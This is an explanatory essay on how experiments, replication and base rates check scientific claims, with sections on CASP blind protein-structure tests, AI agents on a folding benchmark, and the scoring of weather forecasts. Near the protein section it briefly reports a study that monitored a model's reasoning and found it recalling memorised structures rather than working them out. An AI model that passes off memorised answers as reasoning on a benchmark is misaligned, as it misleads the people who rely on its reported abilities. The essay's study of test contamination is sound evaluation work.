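# Experiments and replication as checks on scientific claims, including claims made by AI

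## What an experiment can and cannot establish

An experiment tests a claim about the world. Someone works out what should happen if the claim is true, arranges the conditions, measures the result, and compares it with the prediction. Scientists treat this as the main check on their ideas, but for the past two decades they have argued openly about how often the check goes wrong, because many published findings failed when other teams tested them again. This debate now matters for AI as well. An AI scientist is a system that proposes hypotheses, plans or runs experiments, or analyses results with little human direction. Mo (2026) argues in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that such systems already produce claims faster than people can verify them.

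Suppose an AI system proposes that a certain compound slows the growth of a line of liver cancer cells. Readers can't tell whether this is true from the reasoning alone, however fluent it is. To test the claim, a laboratory adds the compound to some dishes of cells, leaves others alone, and finds fewer cells in the treated dishes after three days. Judging how much more credible this result makes the claim is harder than checking a mathematical claim, because a computer can check a formal proof step by step in a language such as Lean. But Lean establishes only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, as Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) stress in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*. People must still judge whether the assumptions fit the world, and no amount of data can prove a theory in the way that a theorem is proved.

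### The vocabulary of testing

Replication means testing a published claim again with new or independent data, as when a second laboratory grows fresh cells, treats them and counts them. Reproduction means repeating the original analysis on the original data to check the reported numbers, for example by rerunning the calculation from the first laboratory's spreadsheet. Robustness is whether a result survives other defensible analyses of the same data, such as one that leaves out a dish that dried up overnight. Usage varies between fields, and these definitions follow the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* and the University of Stirling's *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility*. A result can pass reproduction and robustness checks and still fail replication, because reanalysing the original data doesn't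 remove a fluke in them.

Effect size is how large a difference or association is, on a stated scale. For example, "twenty per cent fewer cells" is an effect size. To compare studies that measure different things, researchers often divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual measurements) and call the result Cohen's d. For associations, they use the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1.

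Untreated dishes also differ from one another, so a gap can arise by chance. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the compound did nothing. With a p-value of 0.03, an inert compound would produce such a gap in 3 experiments out of 100. People very often misread this as a 3% probability that the compound is inert. Researchers count a result as positive if its p-value is at or below the significance threshold, which is 0.05 by convention. At that threshold, an inert compound will yield a positive result, called a false positive, in 5% of tests.

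Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends heavily on sample size. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, simulated 100,000 experiments in which the true difference was one standard deviation. The difference was detected in 78% of experiments with 16 observations in each group, 46% with eight, and 22% with four.

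Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. If doctors prescribed a drug mainly to younger patients, the patients who took it would tend to live longer than those who didn't, whether or not it worked. If patients are instead assigned to the drug at random, age no longer influences who gets it.

The last term is the base rate, the share of claims of a given kind that are true, before any test. If 10 of every 100 compounds that an AI system proposes actually slow the cells, its base rate is 10%. Researchers know the base rate less often than the other terms, and it greatly affects how much an experiment can establish.

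### How likely a positive result is to be true

A positive result can arise in two ways. Either the claim is true and the study detects it, which happens with probability power × base rate, or the claim is false and chance carries it over the threshold, with probability threshold × (1 − base rate). The probability that a positive result is true is the first quantity as a share of both together:

(power × base rate) ÷ [power × base rate + threshold × (1 − base rate)]

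Statisticians had applied Bayes' theorem to significance tests before *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made the argument famous. Colquhoun applies it to tests of 1,000 candidate drugs, 100 of which work. At 80% power, the tests detect 80 of the working drugs. Of the 900 drugs that don't work, 5%, or 45, also test positive. So 80 of the 125 positive results, or 64%, are true. A reader who took the 5% threshold to be the share of positive results that are false would have expected 95%.

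At 20% power, the same 1,000 tests detect only 20 of the working drugs and still produce 45 false positives, so the probability that a positive result comes from a working drug drops to about 31%. Significant results from small studies also tend to overstate the effect, because an effect reaches significance in a small study mostly when chance has exaggerated it. In Colquhoun's simulations, significant results at 22% power overstated the true difference by about 80%.

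A replication is a second round of the formula, with the first round's result as the base rate. One successful replication at 80% power raises the probability that the claim is true from 64% to about 97%. One failed replication instead lowers it from 64% to about 27%, still well above the original 10%. The arithmetic is easier in odds, as Pauker (2005) points out in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, because each positive result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by power ÷ threshold. This ratio is 16 for a study with 80% power and 4 for one with 20%.

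| Base rate | One positive, 80% power | Two positives, 80% power | One positive, 20% power | Two positives, 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 4% | 14% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% | 31% | 64% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | 80% | 94% |

Two positive results from weak studies provide as much evidence as one from a strong study, but they are much harder to get. If the effect is real, two studies with 20% power will both detect it only 4% of the time.

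The number of attempts matters as much as the number of successes. In *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) considered ten teams testing the same claim, with prior odds of 1 to 10 that it was true and 80% power. If at least three teams report a positive result, the claim is about 90% likely to be true. If we know only that at least one team did, the probability is about 20%, because ten tests of a false claim have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive.

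These figures assume that the studies are independent. If two laboratories buy the same mislabelled cell line, they share the mistake, and their agreement adds less than the multiplication suggests. The 27% also assumes that the replication had 80% power. Teams often plan a replication around the published effect size, which may be inflated, so the true power may be lower. If it was 50%, a failed replication lowers the claim's probability only from 64% to about 48%. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) examined the statistical methods that researchers use to call a replication a success or a failure. They found that at typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often provide too little information for a definite verdict. This limit matters when interpreting any headline rate, such as the 55% of claims that replicated in *Investigating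 the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026).

A bigger study can only partly replace a second one. Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, shows that if 10% of tested hypotheses are true and the significance threshold is 5%, the probability that a positive result is true cannot exceed 69%, even with an infinite sample and perfect power. This is because a larger sample does not lower the false positive rate. A stricter threshold raises that limit, and geneticists have adopted one. When they scan the whole genome for variants linked to a disease, perhaps one candidate in 100,000 is real, so at the usual threshold nearly every positive would be false. They now require a p-value below 0.00000005, at which Pollanen puts the probability that a positive is true at 99.4%.

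A stricter significance threshold or a larger sample doesn't remove confounding. If age affects both who is prescribed a drug and who survives, a larger study measures the misleading association more precisely. As the sample grows, a positive result becomes nearly certain whether or not the drug works, so the probability that the claim is true stays near the base rate, as though nobody had done the study. A replication with the same confounder will also succeed, even if the drug doesn't work.

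### Bias, and the quarrel over Ioannidis's conclusion

The calculation so far assumes honest analysis and complete reporting. Ioannidis added a bias term, u, for the share of otherwise negative analyses that researchers present as positive through selective reporting, changed definitions or repeated analysis until something is significant. With u at 10%, the power of the study in the worked example rises from 80% to 82%, but its false positive rate rises from 5% to 14.5%. The probability that a positive result is true therefore falls from 64% to about 39%.

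He then put in values for different kinds of research. A positive result from a large, well-run randomised trial of a treatment with an even chance of working came out about 85% likely to be true. For a well-powered exploratory study in epidemiology, with prior odds of 1 to 10, the figure was about 20%, and for searches through thousands of genes it was far lower. Since most research resembles the last two examples more than the first, he concluded that most published findings are false.

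The main published objection came from two specialists in statistical inference, Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*. They agreed that false claims are more common than many suspect but found Ioannidis's proof partly circular. His model treats all significant results alike, so a p-value of 0.001 counts no more than one of 0.049, and its bias term removes most of the remaining evidence. They observed that, under those two assumptions, the only study designs whose findings are more than 50% likely to be true are those to which he had given a prior probability of 50% or more.

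Ioannidis (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Author's Reply*, answered that his equations work with any significance threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 anyway. He also defended the bias term, arguing that a finding cannot be more than 50% credible unless bias is below the prior odds. In the worked example those odds are 1 to 9, or 0.11, so with a bias of 0.10, a positive finding from even a flawless test would be only about 53% credible.

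Which side has the stronger argument depends on the p-value. For p-values just under 0.05, Ioannidis, if anything, overestimates the share of results that are true. When Colquhoun simulated experiments in which 10% of the tested effects were real, 76% of the results with p-values between 0.045 and 0.05 were false positives, even without bias. The objection is strong for very small p-values, because a constant bias term u implies that researchers can massage a result past 0.00000005 as easily as past 0.05, which is hard to believe.

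Evidence from the literature does not support a single estimate, for all of science, of the share of significant results that are false positives. Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, collected p-values from the abstracts of clinical trials in five medical journals and estimated that at most 13% of the significant results were false positives (uncertainty range 8% to 21%). That is close to what Ioannidis had assumed for good trials. An earlier analysis estimated about 49% for a set of psychology findings that other teams had tested again. All such estimates depend on a guess about which results journals decline to publish. Cao, Yi and Habiger (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for False Discovery Rate Estimation with Published p-Values*, show that a wrong guess can make the estimate too high or too low, and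 cite a case in which including p-values of exactly 0.05 was enough to raise it from 14% to 20%.

The remaining dispute is mostly about the base rate. One reply to Colquhoun, *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, uses his own diagram to show that if 55% of a scientist's hypotheses are correct, only 5% of the positive results at 80% power are false. A low base rate need not be anyone's fault. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) argues that exploratory research will produce many false findings even when design and practice are sound, and that the remedy is to recognise the role of validation studies. For AI-generated hypotheses, researchers need to measure the base rate separately for each system, which takes laboratory time that is already short.

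### When a test fails

The formula treats a claim as true or false and a test as positive or negative. It doesn't show what a negative result refutes. Suppose the treated cells grow as fast as the untreated ones. The compound may be ineffective. It may also have decayed in the freezer or never entered the cells, the dose may have been too low, or the cells may not be the line named on the label. The prediction of slower growth followed from the hypothesis together with these background assumptions. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

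The physicist Pierre Duhem made this argument about physics in 1906. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to knowledge in general, arguing that we can keep any statement despite contrary evidence if we change enough of the others. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

The physicist Giacomo Morpurgo searched for free quarks, which carry one third or two thirds of the electron's charge, using a modern version of the apparatus with which Robert Millikan had measured that charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), he at first found a continuous spread of charges rather than only whole charges or thirds. He attributed this to the apparatus and moved two metal plates further apart. He then found only whole charges and reported that he had found no free quarks.

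The sociologist Andrew Pickering thought Morpurgo had adjusted his equipment, and his understanding of it, until the results suited a theory he was prepared to accept. According to the encyclopedia, Morpurgo had better grounds. Experiments since Millikan's had found charge in whole units, so an apparatus that could not recover them was faulty whatever one thought about quarks. This seems right, and scientists usually deal with the problem Duhem and Quine raised in the same way, by testing their background assumptions separately on cases where they already know the answer.

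It helps to have those assumptions in writing. Medvedev and colleagues built a system in which an AI agent answers a scientific question with a Lean proof and a person approves or rejects each assumption behind it. One task was to predict when a cup of coffee would cool to 60 °C, and the person had to judge assumptions such as the heat-loss law. Across four such tasks, nobody had to read more than 97 lines. A cell experiment has no such list, and the assumption that fails is often one nobody thought to write down.

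### The experimenter's regress

Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, described a problem that arises when nobody knows, as Morpurgo did, what a working apparatus should show. In *Changing Order* (1985), he called it the experimenter's regress. He argued that to know whether a result is correct, experimenters must know that their apparatus works. But to know that a new apparatus works, they must see it give the correct result, which is what is in dispute.

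Collins's main example was the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed to have detected gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. Six other experiments failed to find them. Whether Weber's detector was good and the other six bad, or the reverse, depended on whether the waves were there. Collins argued that no formal criterion could decide between these two possibilities, and that the physicists ended the dispute by negotiation, in which careers and interests counted along with the data.

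The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin, who replied to Collins in several works, including *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999), thought that the physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's results. The critics had fed acoustic pulses of known energy into their detectors and had picked them up, while Weber's apparatus and method of analysis missed such pulses. The critics exchanged data and programs, and when they ran Weber's preferred method on their own data, they still found nothing. Weber had also admitted a programming error that created spurious coincidences between his two detectors, and had reported coincidences between recordings that in fact began hours apart.

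Collins objects that the test pulses are only a stand-in, so someone must still assume that a gravitational wave would act on the detector as a pulse does. Weber's critics had partly addressed this by also searching for longer signals. Franklin grants that physicists applied no formal rule and that none of these checks guarantees a correct result. He claims only that independent checks can give good reasons to trust an instrument before anyone agrees on what it ought to find. Judging by the Weber case, he is right, though those reasons are weaker the less the test signal resembles the real one.

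The laboratory with the liver cancer cells can likewise treat a third set of dishes with a drug already known to slow this cell line. Biologists call this a positive control. If those cells keep growing at full speed, something is wrong with the test, and the result for the new compound means little either way. If they slow down, the test can detect an effect at least as strong as the known drug's, but it may still miss a weaker one.

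## Blind tests of protein structure prediction

A positive control is useful because the experimenter already knows what the drug does. Similarly, in blind tests of protein structure prediction, laboratory researchers know each protein's structure and withhold it until the predictors have submitted their predictions.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty kinds that a cell joins in the order its genes specify. Biologists call each link in the chain a residue, and a typical protein has a few hundred. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, and much of what the protein does depends on that shape, including which drugs fit the pockets on its surface. A protein's structure is the positions of its atoms. Biologists give distances in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, and neighbouring residues are about 3.8 Å apart.

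Laboratories measure protein structures in three main ways. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, shine X-rays through it, and calculate the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze the molecules in a thin film of ice, photograph many of them with a beam of electrons, and combine the blurred pictures by computer into one sharp shape. In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), they place a solution of the protein in a strong magnet, use pulses of radio waves to find which atoms lie close together, and calculate shapes that fit those distances. Any of these methods can take months or years, partly because many proteins fall apart outside the cell or don't crystallise.

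Sequencing a protein is cheap compared with determining its structure by experiment, so biologists have long wanted to calculate the structure from the sequence. If each residue could take only three positions relative to the one before, a chain of 100 residues would have 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, possible shapes, too many for any computer to try. The right fold is also hard to identify because it often has only slightly less energy than many wrong ones. Researchers therefore used evolutionary relationships between proteins. If a related protein already had a known structure, they used it as a template. Otherwise, they compared the sequences of many relatives and looked for pairs of residues that had changed together. When two residues touch, a change in one often requires a change in the other for the protein to keep working, so such pairs indicate which parts of the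 chain lie side by side.

### How CASP works

Before the 1990s, researchers usually tested a prediction method on structures that others had already published. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that this risked biasing the predictions toward the known results, even when researchers took care. Someone who tries twenty versions of a program and keeps the one that best reproduces the known structures learns little about how well it will predict the next one. In 1994 John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) to address this problem. It runs every two years and accepts only blind predictions, which researchers submit before they can see the measured result.

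In each round, researchers who have solved a structure, or are about to, offer it as a target and keep it out of papers, preprints, conference talks and the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures. The organisers release the sequence, and teams submit their models of the structure before a deadline, marking the one they think best. When the laboratory hands over its measured coordinates, a computer compares every model with them. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the category they judge, then interpret the scores. According to CASP, the 2026 round released its first sequences in the last week of April and was to publish its results the day before a conference that opened on 30 November. The whole test took about seven months, with a little over four spent collecting models and measurements and most of the rest spent on the assessors' evaluation.

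The usual score for a single protein is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. A program lays the model over the measured structure and counts the percentage of residues that lie within 1 Å of their measured positions. It does the same for 2, 4 and 8 Å, moving the model each time to fit as many residues as it can, and averages the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P<sub>1</sub> + P<sub>2</sub> + P<sub>4</sub> + P<sub>8</sub>) ÷ 4

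If a model of a 200-residue protein places 120 residues within 1 Å of their measured positions, 160 within 2 Å, 190 within 4 Å and all 200 within 8 Å, the percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, and their average, the GDT_TS score, is 83.75. An older measure, the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), is a kind of average distance between the model and the measured structure. One misplaced tail can greatly increase the RMSD of an otherwise excellent model, but it lowers GDT_TS by only a few points. Moult has informally said that a model is competitive with experiment at a score of about 90. An arbitrary shape of the right length usually scores around 20 or less.

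### From 1994 to the plateau of 2024

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) recall in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that assessors in CASP's early rounds mainly asked whether the methods were useful at all. Progress was slow. In 2008 Zhang-Server, an automatic entry and one of the best that year, scored an average of about 64 over 123 targets, going by the totals in the University of Reading's *CASP8 results TS1 123 targets*.

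DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered AlphaFold in the 2018 round of CASP. AlphaFold is a neural network trained on the Protein Data Bank to predict distances between residues from paired changes and other patterns in related sequences. In that round, predictors got the overall fold of most proteins right for the first time, according to CASP's call for targets for 2026. Two years later a redesigned version, AlphaFold 2, reached a median GDT_TS of 92.4, by DeepMind's account. Its models for 70 of the nearly 100 targets were as accurate as experiment, according to The Decoder's *CASP15*. The 2022 round brought a similar jump for complexes, in which several chains fit together. After the 2024 round, CASP16, the organisers wrote of a plateau.

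Scores for single proteins have plateaued partly because there is little room left for improvement. In the table that CASP published for the 2024 round, the first-placed entry, Yang-Server, averaged 87.6 over 84 domains (a domain is a part of a protein that folds as a unit). AF3-server, named after DeepMind's 2024 model AlphaFold 3, came 26th with an average of 86.3, only 1.3 points lower. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* describes single-domain folds as nearly solved, since predictors found the fold of every target. The remaining difficulties are in details, such as irregular stretches of chain or proteins that change shape when another chain presses against them.

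Predictions of protein complexes still have room to improve. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that in 2024 even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy. That was a moderate improvement on 2022, and it probably came from AlphaFold 3 and from the top groups generating very large numbers of models and then trying to pick out the good ones.

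### CASP17

The organisers of CASP17, the 2026 round, focused it on tasks that deep learning still does badly. More than 260 groups registered. In an interim count, CASP listed 35 RNA targets and 31 protein targets, although the contest began with single proteins.

Immune complexes got their own category. Drug developers want to know exactly how an antibody fits together with its antigen, the molecule it binds. AlphaFold 2 predicts these complexes less well because the two partners haven't evolved together, so their sequences lack the paired changes that reveal contacts. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* describes two ways around this: generating models in bulk, and redesigning the network to depend less on evolutionary pairs, as AlphaFold 3 does. Neither had solved the problem by 2024. More than 30% of the complexes in that year's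 round were very hard, especially the antibody–antigen pairs, and *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that each group got only about a quarter of the hard ones right. In *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16*, however, the laboratories that supplied the targets cite three complexes with antibodies or nanobodies (small antibody fragments) as signs that accurate models of the binding surface are becoming feasible, along with two others where the difficulties remain.

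For ligands, the small molecules that include most drugs, deep learning in 2024 often fell short of experimental accuracy, especially when the archive held few similar complexes. Results for nucleic acids were worse. The organisers note that deep learning methods usually did no better than classical ones in blind tests of RNA structure prediction, despite earlier claims that deep learning had solved the problem. Both kinds of method failed badly on RNA molecules with no relative of known structure. Newer methods may do better. Zhang (2026), in *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构*, reported that RNAbpFlow, a model from Virginia Tech, correctly predicted 12 of 14 RNA targets in a blind benchmark, compared with 8 for AlphaFold 3. The benchmark was small, and the developers planned to enter the model in CASP17, which offered more than twice as many targets.

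Another category covered proteins and RNA that switch between several shapes. Where a laboratory has measured each shape separately, assessors can score the models in the ordinary way. For other molecules, they have only indirect data, such as how a solution of the molecules scatters X-rays, and they check whether the submitted set of shapes would produce the same data. This test is weaker because quite different sets of shapes can fit the same measurements.

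Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the Xinhua news agency that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins, immune complexes, complexes overall, and predicting how many copies of each chain a complex contains. The team's system, EnsembleFold, widens the search for related sequences, runs several prediction engines in parallel, and then selects among the results.

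The news came from the winners' own supercomputing centre and gives ranks without scores. Readers therefore can't tell whether the best team now gets a quarter or three quarters of the hard antibody complexes right, and the news doesn't cover ligands or multiple shapes. CASP's rankings are relative. According to its *TS Analysis* for the 2020 round, the organisers convert each raw score into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which a model beats the average model for that target. If the average model of some antibody complex scores 30, with a standard deviation of 5, a model that scores 40 gets an excellent z-score of 2, even though it would mislead a chemist who relied on it to design a drug. The assessors' papers should give the absolute figures, but after the 2024 round those papers took about a year to come out.

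### What makes the check clear, and what it costs

Few scientific claims are tested as cleanly as a CASP model. People with no stake in any prediction have already measured the protein's structure, the predictors can't see the result, and a computer can quickly compare the model with it. Luck also has little effect on the score. Chance produced 36% of the positive results in the example of the 1,000 candidate drugs, but with 10<sup>47</sup> possible shapes, a team can't score 90 by chance. The experimenters also avoid Collins's regress, because crystallographers established that their instruments work long before there were predictions to judge.

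Blind tests mostly depend on a laboratory having already found the answer. A protein or crystal newly designed by an AI system has no hidden answer, and someone must make it before anyone can test it. Even for natural proteins, targets are limited. Laboratories have provided about 1,300 in sixteen rounds, or about 80 per round. Good targets have also become scarcer as the methods have improved. The organisers now advise laboratories that if AlphaFold 3 can model a structure well, it's probably too easy for CASP. This makes sense for a contest meant to drive progress, but it means that each round's average score reflects deliberately difficult proteins. Predictions for an ordinary enzyme should be better than that average, and similar scores from one round to the next may hide progress on harder proteins.

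Larger test sets exist. In August 2026, OpenBind, an open drug-discovery project, released 717 new structures of proteins with bound ligands (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). That is more than half of what CASP has gathered in three decades. But once such structures are public, developers can train on them, so they can fairly test only models whose training ended before the release.

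The measured structure also contains errors. Crystal packing can push a flexible loop into a position it rarely takes in the cell, and an NMR structure is a set of shapes that fit the data about equally well. A score of 50 clearly means the model is wrong, but the small disagreement that remains at 93 may come from the measurement. After the 2020 round, laboratories used AlphaFold 2's models to solve four structures they had been unable to determine, and to improve one they had considered finished.

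CASP costs little to run, but it nearly closed in 2025. According to news reports that boboviz (2025) copied into the forum thread *CASP17?*, its grant from the US National Institutes of Health had run out, and the agency hadn't answered a request to renew it for $800,000. Emergency money from the University of California, Davis, would last until 8 August, and the university had told the two researchers who ran the programme that their jobs would end. In late July DeepMind, whose AlphaFold is among the methods CASP judges, promised a one-time gift to keep the programme going for about a year. The separation of roles limits the harm this conflict of interest could do, because neither the organisers nor DeepMind has the answers until the laboratories hand them over. But a public test is fragile when it depends on the largest company in its field for money.

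### How well models judge themselves

Nobody will measure most of the structures that biologists now look up, so users depend on the model's estimate of its own accuracy. AlphaFold gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which predicts how well the residue's surroundings will match experiment. For complexes and ligands, users look mainly at ipTM, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the model has placed the parts relative to one another. Neither score is a probability. If a model gave well-calibrated probabilities, about 80% of the interfaces it gave an 80% chance of being right would be right. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (2026) is an attempt to convert confidence scores into probabilities of this kind.

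The organisers of CASP consider the estimates that teams attach to their own protein models consistently reliable. The evidence is less favourable for other kinds of structure. *PRETZEL* (2026) tested four models on 285 complexes with cyclic peptides, which are short chains closed into a ring. The correlation between ipTM, a confidence score, and the error in the peptide's position ran from −0.36 for the weakest model to −0.51 for the strongest, so confidence accounted for 13% to 26% of the variation in error. Many predictions with an ipTM above 0.8 were still more than 5 Å off. Confidence also had no detectable relation to whether the model had closed the ring correctly, which is basic chemistry. A user could reasonably discard the lowest-scoring predictions, but couldn't trust a prediction just because its score was high. CASP17 was the first round to ask teams to assess their own models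 of ligand complexes and nucleic acids in this way.

One remedy is to run the model many times. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) reports a test in which seven models each placed every ligand 25 times. The more closely a model's 25 positions agreed, the more often its top-ranked position was correct, defined mainly as within 2 Å of the measured position. Agreement separated good predictions from bad ones better than ipTM did. It is still indirect evidence, because 25 runs of one network share the same training and can repeat the same error, just as two laboratories can if they use the same mislabelled cell line.

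Selecting the best model matters because teams now get much of their accuracy from generating many models. In 2024 two of the strongest entrants, MULTICOM and Kiharalab, produced the best models of complexes, but much of their lead disappeared when the assessors counted only the model that each team had ranked first. *Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16* (Fadini, 2025) covers a separate task in the same round, which was to find the best five among thousands of ready-made models. AI agents also have trouble with selection. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) describes an agent that rearranges the related sequences it feeds to AlphaFold 3. For one complex, the agent kept a model from the default input that scored 0.03 over one from a rearranged input that scored 0.65. In other cases it correctly chose the improved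 model.

General-purpose AI systems have recently attempted structure prediction too. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) gave 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the sequences from CASP16 and a fixed time limit, and barred them from using any specialised neural network. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it couldn't. With the databases, agents scored nearly as high as AlphaFold 3 on proteins that had a close template, but less than half as high on proteins without one.

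The benchmark also examined pairs of attempts by the same agent in one session. To choose the better of the two, an agent can use Rosetta, a long-established modelling program that estimates the energy of a shape, or a force field, which is a set of equations for the forces between atoms. Choosing by feedback from these tools was barely more accurate than guessing. An agent with two attempts at a protein therefore has very little basis for deciding which to submit, and more attempts won't help much until it has a better way to compare them.

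These scores are also less secure than CASP's own, because the correct structures were public by the time the agents were tested. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang tested an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos 5.1, monitored its reasoning for signs of memorisation, and concluded that it was remembering proteins more than working them out. The closed-book average of 24 suggests that the agents in this benchmark had not memorised much of the detail for these targets. But an agent could have memorised a few of the proteins without raising the average much, and only a test on sequences whose structures are still unpublished would rule that out.

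## Weather forecasts and climate projections

A weather forecast is a blind prediction, made before the weather happens, so the answer can't have been memorised. Within days, stations, balloons and satellites measure the actual weather. Climate models use much the same physics as weather models, since both calculate how air moves and how energy passes between the sun, the atmosphere, the land and the sea. But a climate projection concerns averages over decades, so it may not be possible to check it until after the people who made it have retired.

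### How meteorologists score a forecast

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how the air in each one changes over short time steps. In 2023 most global models had cells less than 25 km across, according to *WeatherBench 2*, a benchmark for global forecasts (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023). Individual clouds are smaller than these cells, so modellers approximate their effects with formulas that contain adjustable numbers.

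Observations don't cover every grid cell, so forecasters combine them with a recent short forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. They call this estimate an analysis. A reanalysis applies the same method to past decades, using one fixed model. ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), is the most widely used reanalysis and covers every hour since 1940. Researchers usually score forecasts against an analysis or reanalysis because it covers the whole globe, and sometimes directly against weather station measurements.

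The most common score is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 °C have an RMSE of about 2.6 °C, more than their plain average of 2 °C, because squaring gives large errors extra weight. The RMSE therefore favors cautious forecasts. Suppose a cold front has an even chance of arriving before noon, which would make the temperature 20 °C instead of 30 °C. A forecast of 25 °C is always wrong by 5 °C, so its RMSE is 5 °C. A forecast of 30 °C is right half the time and wrong by 10 °C otherwise, so its RMSE is about 7 °C. The forecast of 25 °C gets the better score even though the temperature will not be 25 °C.

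The anomaly correlation is the correlation between predicted and observed departures from the usual weather for the place and date. A perfect forecast scores 1, and someone who predicts the usual weather every day scores 0, so forecasters get no credit for knowing that July is warmer than January. ECMWF considers forecasts that score below 0.6 no longer useful for predicting where large weather systems will be.

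Forecasting centres also run ensembles, which are sets of 10 to 100 forecasts from slightly different starting states, to estimate how likely each outcome is. A common score for them is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = E|X − Y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here Y is the observed value, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E means the average. The first term penalises distance from the outcome, and the second rewards spread. In the cold-front example, a forecast that gives even chances to 20 °C and 30 °C scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 whichever happens. The single forecast of 25 °C has no spread and scores 5, and a confident forecast of 30 °C also averages 5. A forecaster therefore gets the best score by stating the uncertainty honestly.

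Forecasts have improved steadily by such measures. In a 2015 review in *Nature*, Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet put the gain at about one day per decade, so that a six-day forecast was by then as accurate as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. Some years are easier to forecast than others, so ECMWF compares its current forecasts with those of the older, unchanging model behind ERA5. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that an upgrade in November 2024 improved ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of the upper air more than any other single upgrade since 2011. Small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is no longer useful, which limits how far ahead forecasts can reach. Rasp and colleagues cite estimates that useful forecasts for the middle latitudes reach about 10 days ahead and could never reach much beyond 15.

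### How AI models won adoption

The first neural networks for global forecasting, around 2018 to 2021, used coarse grids and were much less accurate than physics-based models, but this had changed by the end of 2022. Google DeepMind's GraphCast was trained on four decades of ERA5 data. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, then repeats the process with its own output. Training took four weeks on 32 specialised chips, but a ten-day forecast then takes about a minute on one chip. ECMWF's physics model needs about 50 minutes on 64 large computers for a 15-day forecast. GraphCast was also more accurate than ECMWF's best single forecast on many measures.

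Researchers could establish this quickly because they had many forecasts to score. Rasp and colleagues scored two a day throughout 2020, or 732 in all, each at many lead times and over the whole globe. Weather is similar from one day to the next, so these are not 732 independent tests, but a year is still enough to show a difference of a few per cent in most scores. The benchmark's designers warned that a year is not enough for hurricanes and heatwaves.

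Tests on past years can also give models information that a real forecaster wouldn't have. The AI models in the benchmark started from ERA5, whose estimate for midnight uses observations made up to nine hours later. GraphCast's error rose by up to 5% when it started at hours whose estimates used fewer hours of later observations. Live forecasts remove this advantage. ECMWF built its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), and by May 2024 was running it four times a day alongside the physics model, as Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) describe in *AIFS*.

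ECMWF made its AI forecasting model, AIFS, operational on 25 February 2025, little more than two years after the GraphCast paper, and added an ensemble version that July. Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS's errors in the medium range were typically 5–15% smaller than those of the physics model. For rain, the improvement amounted to half a day to a day of extra lead time, which would have taken roughly five to ten years at the earlier rate of progress.

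Google DeepMind's GenCast produces probability forecasts. It starts from random noise and refines it into a plausible next state of the atmosphere, so repeated runs produce an ensemble of different forecasts. In tests its developers published in 2024, it beat ECMWF's ensemble on about 97% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time.

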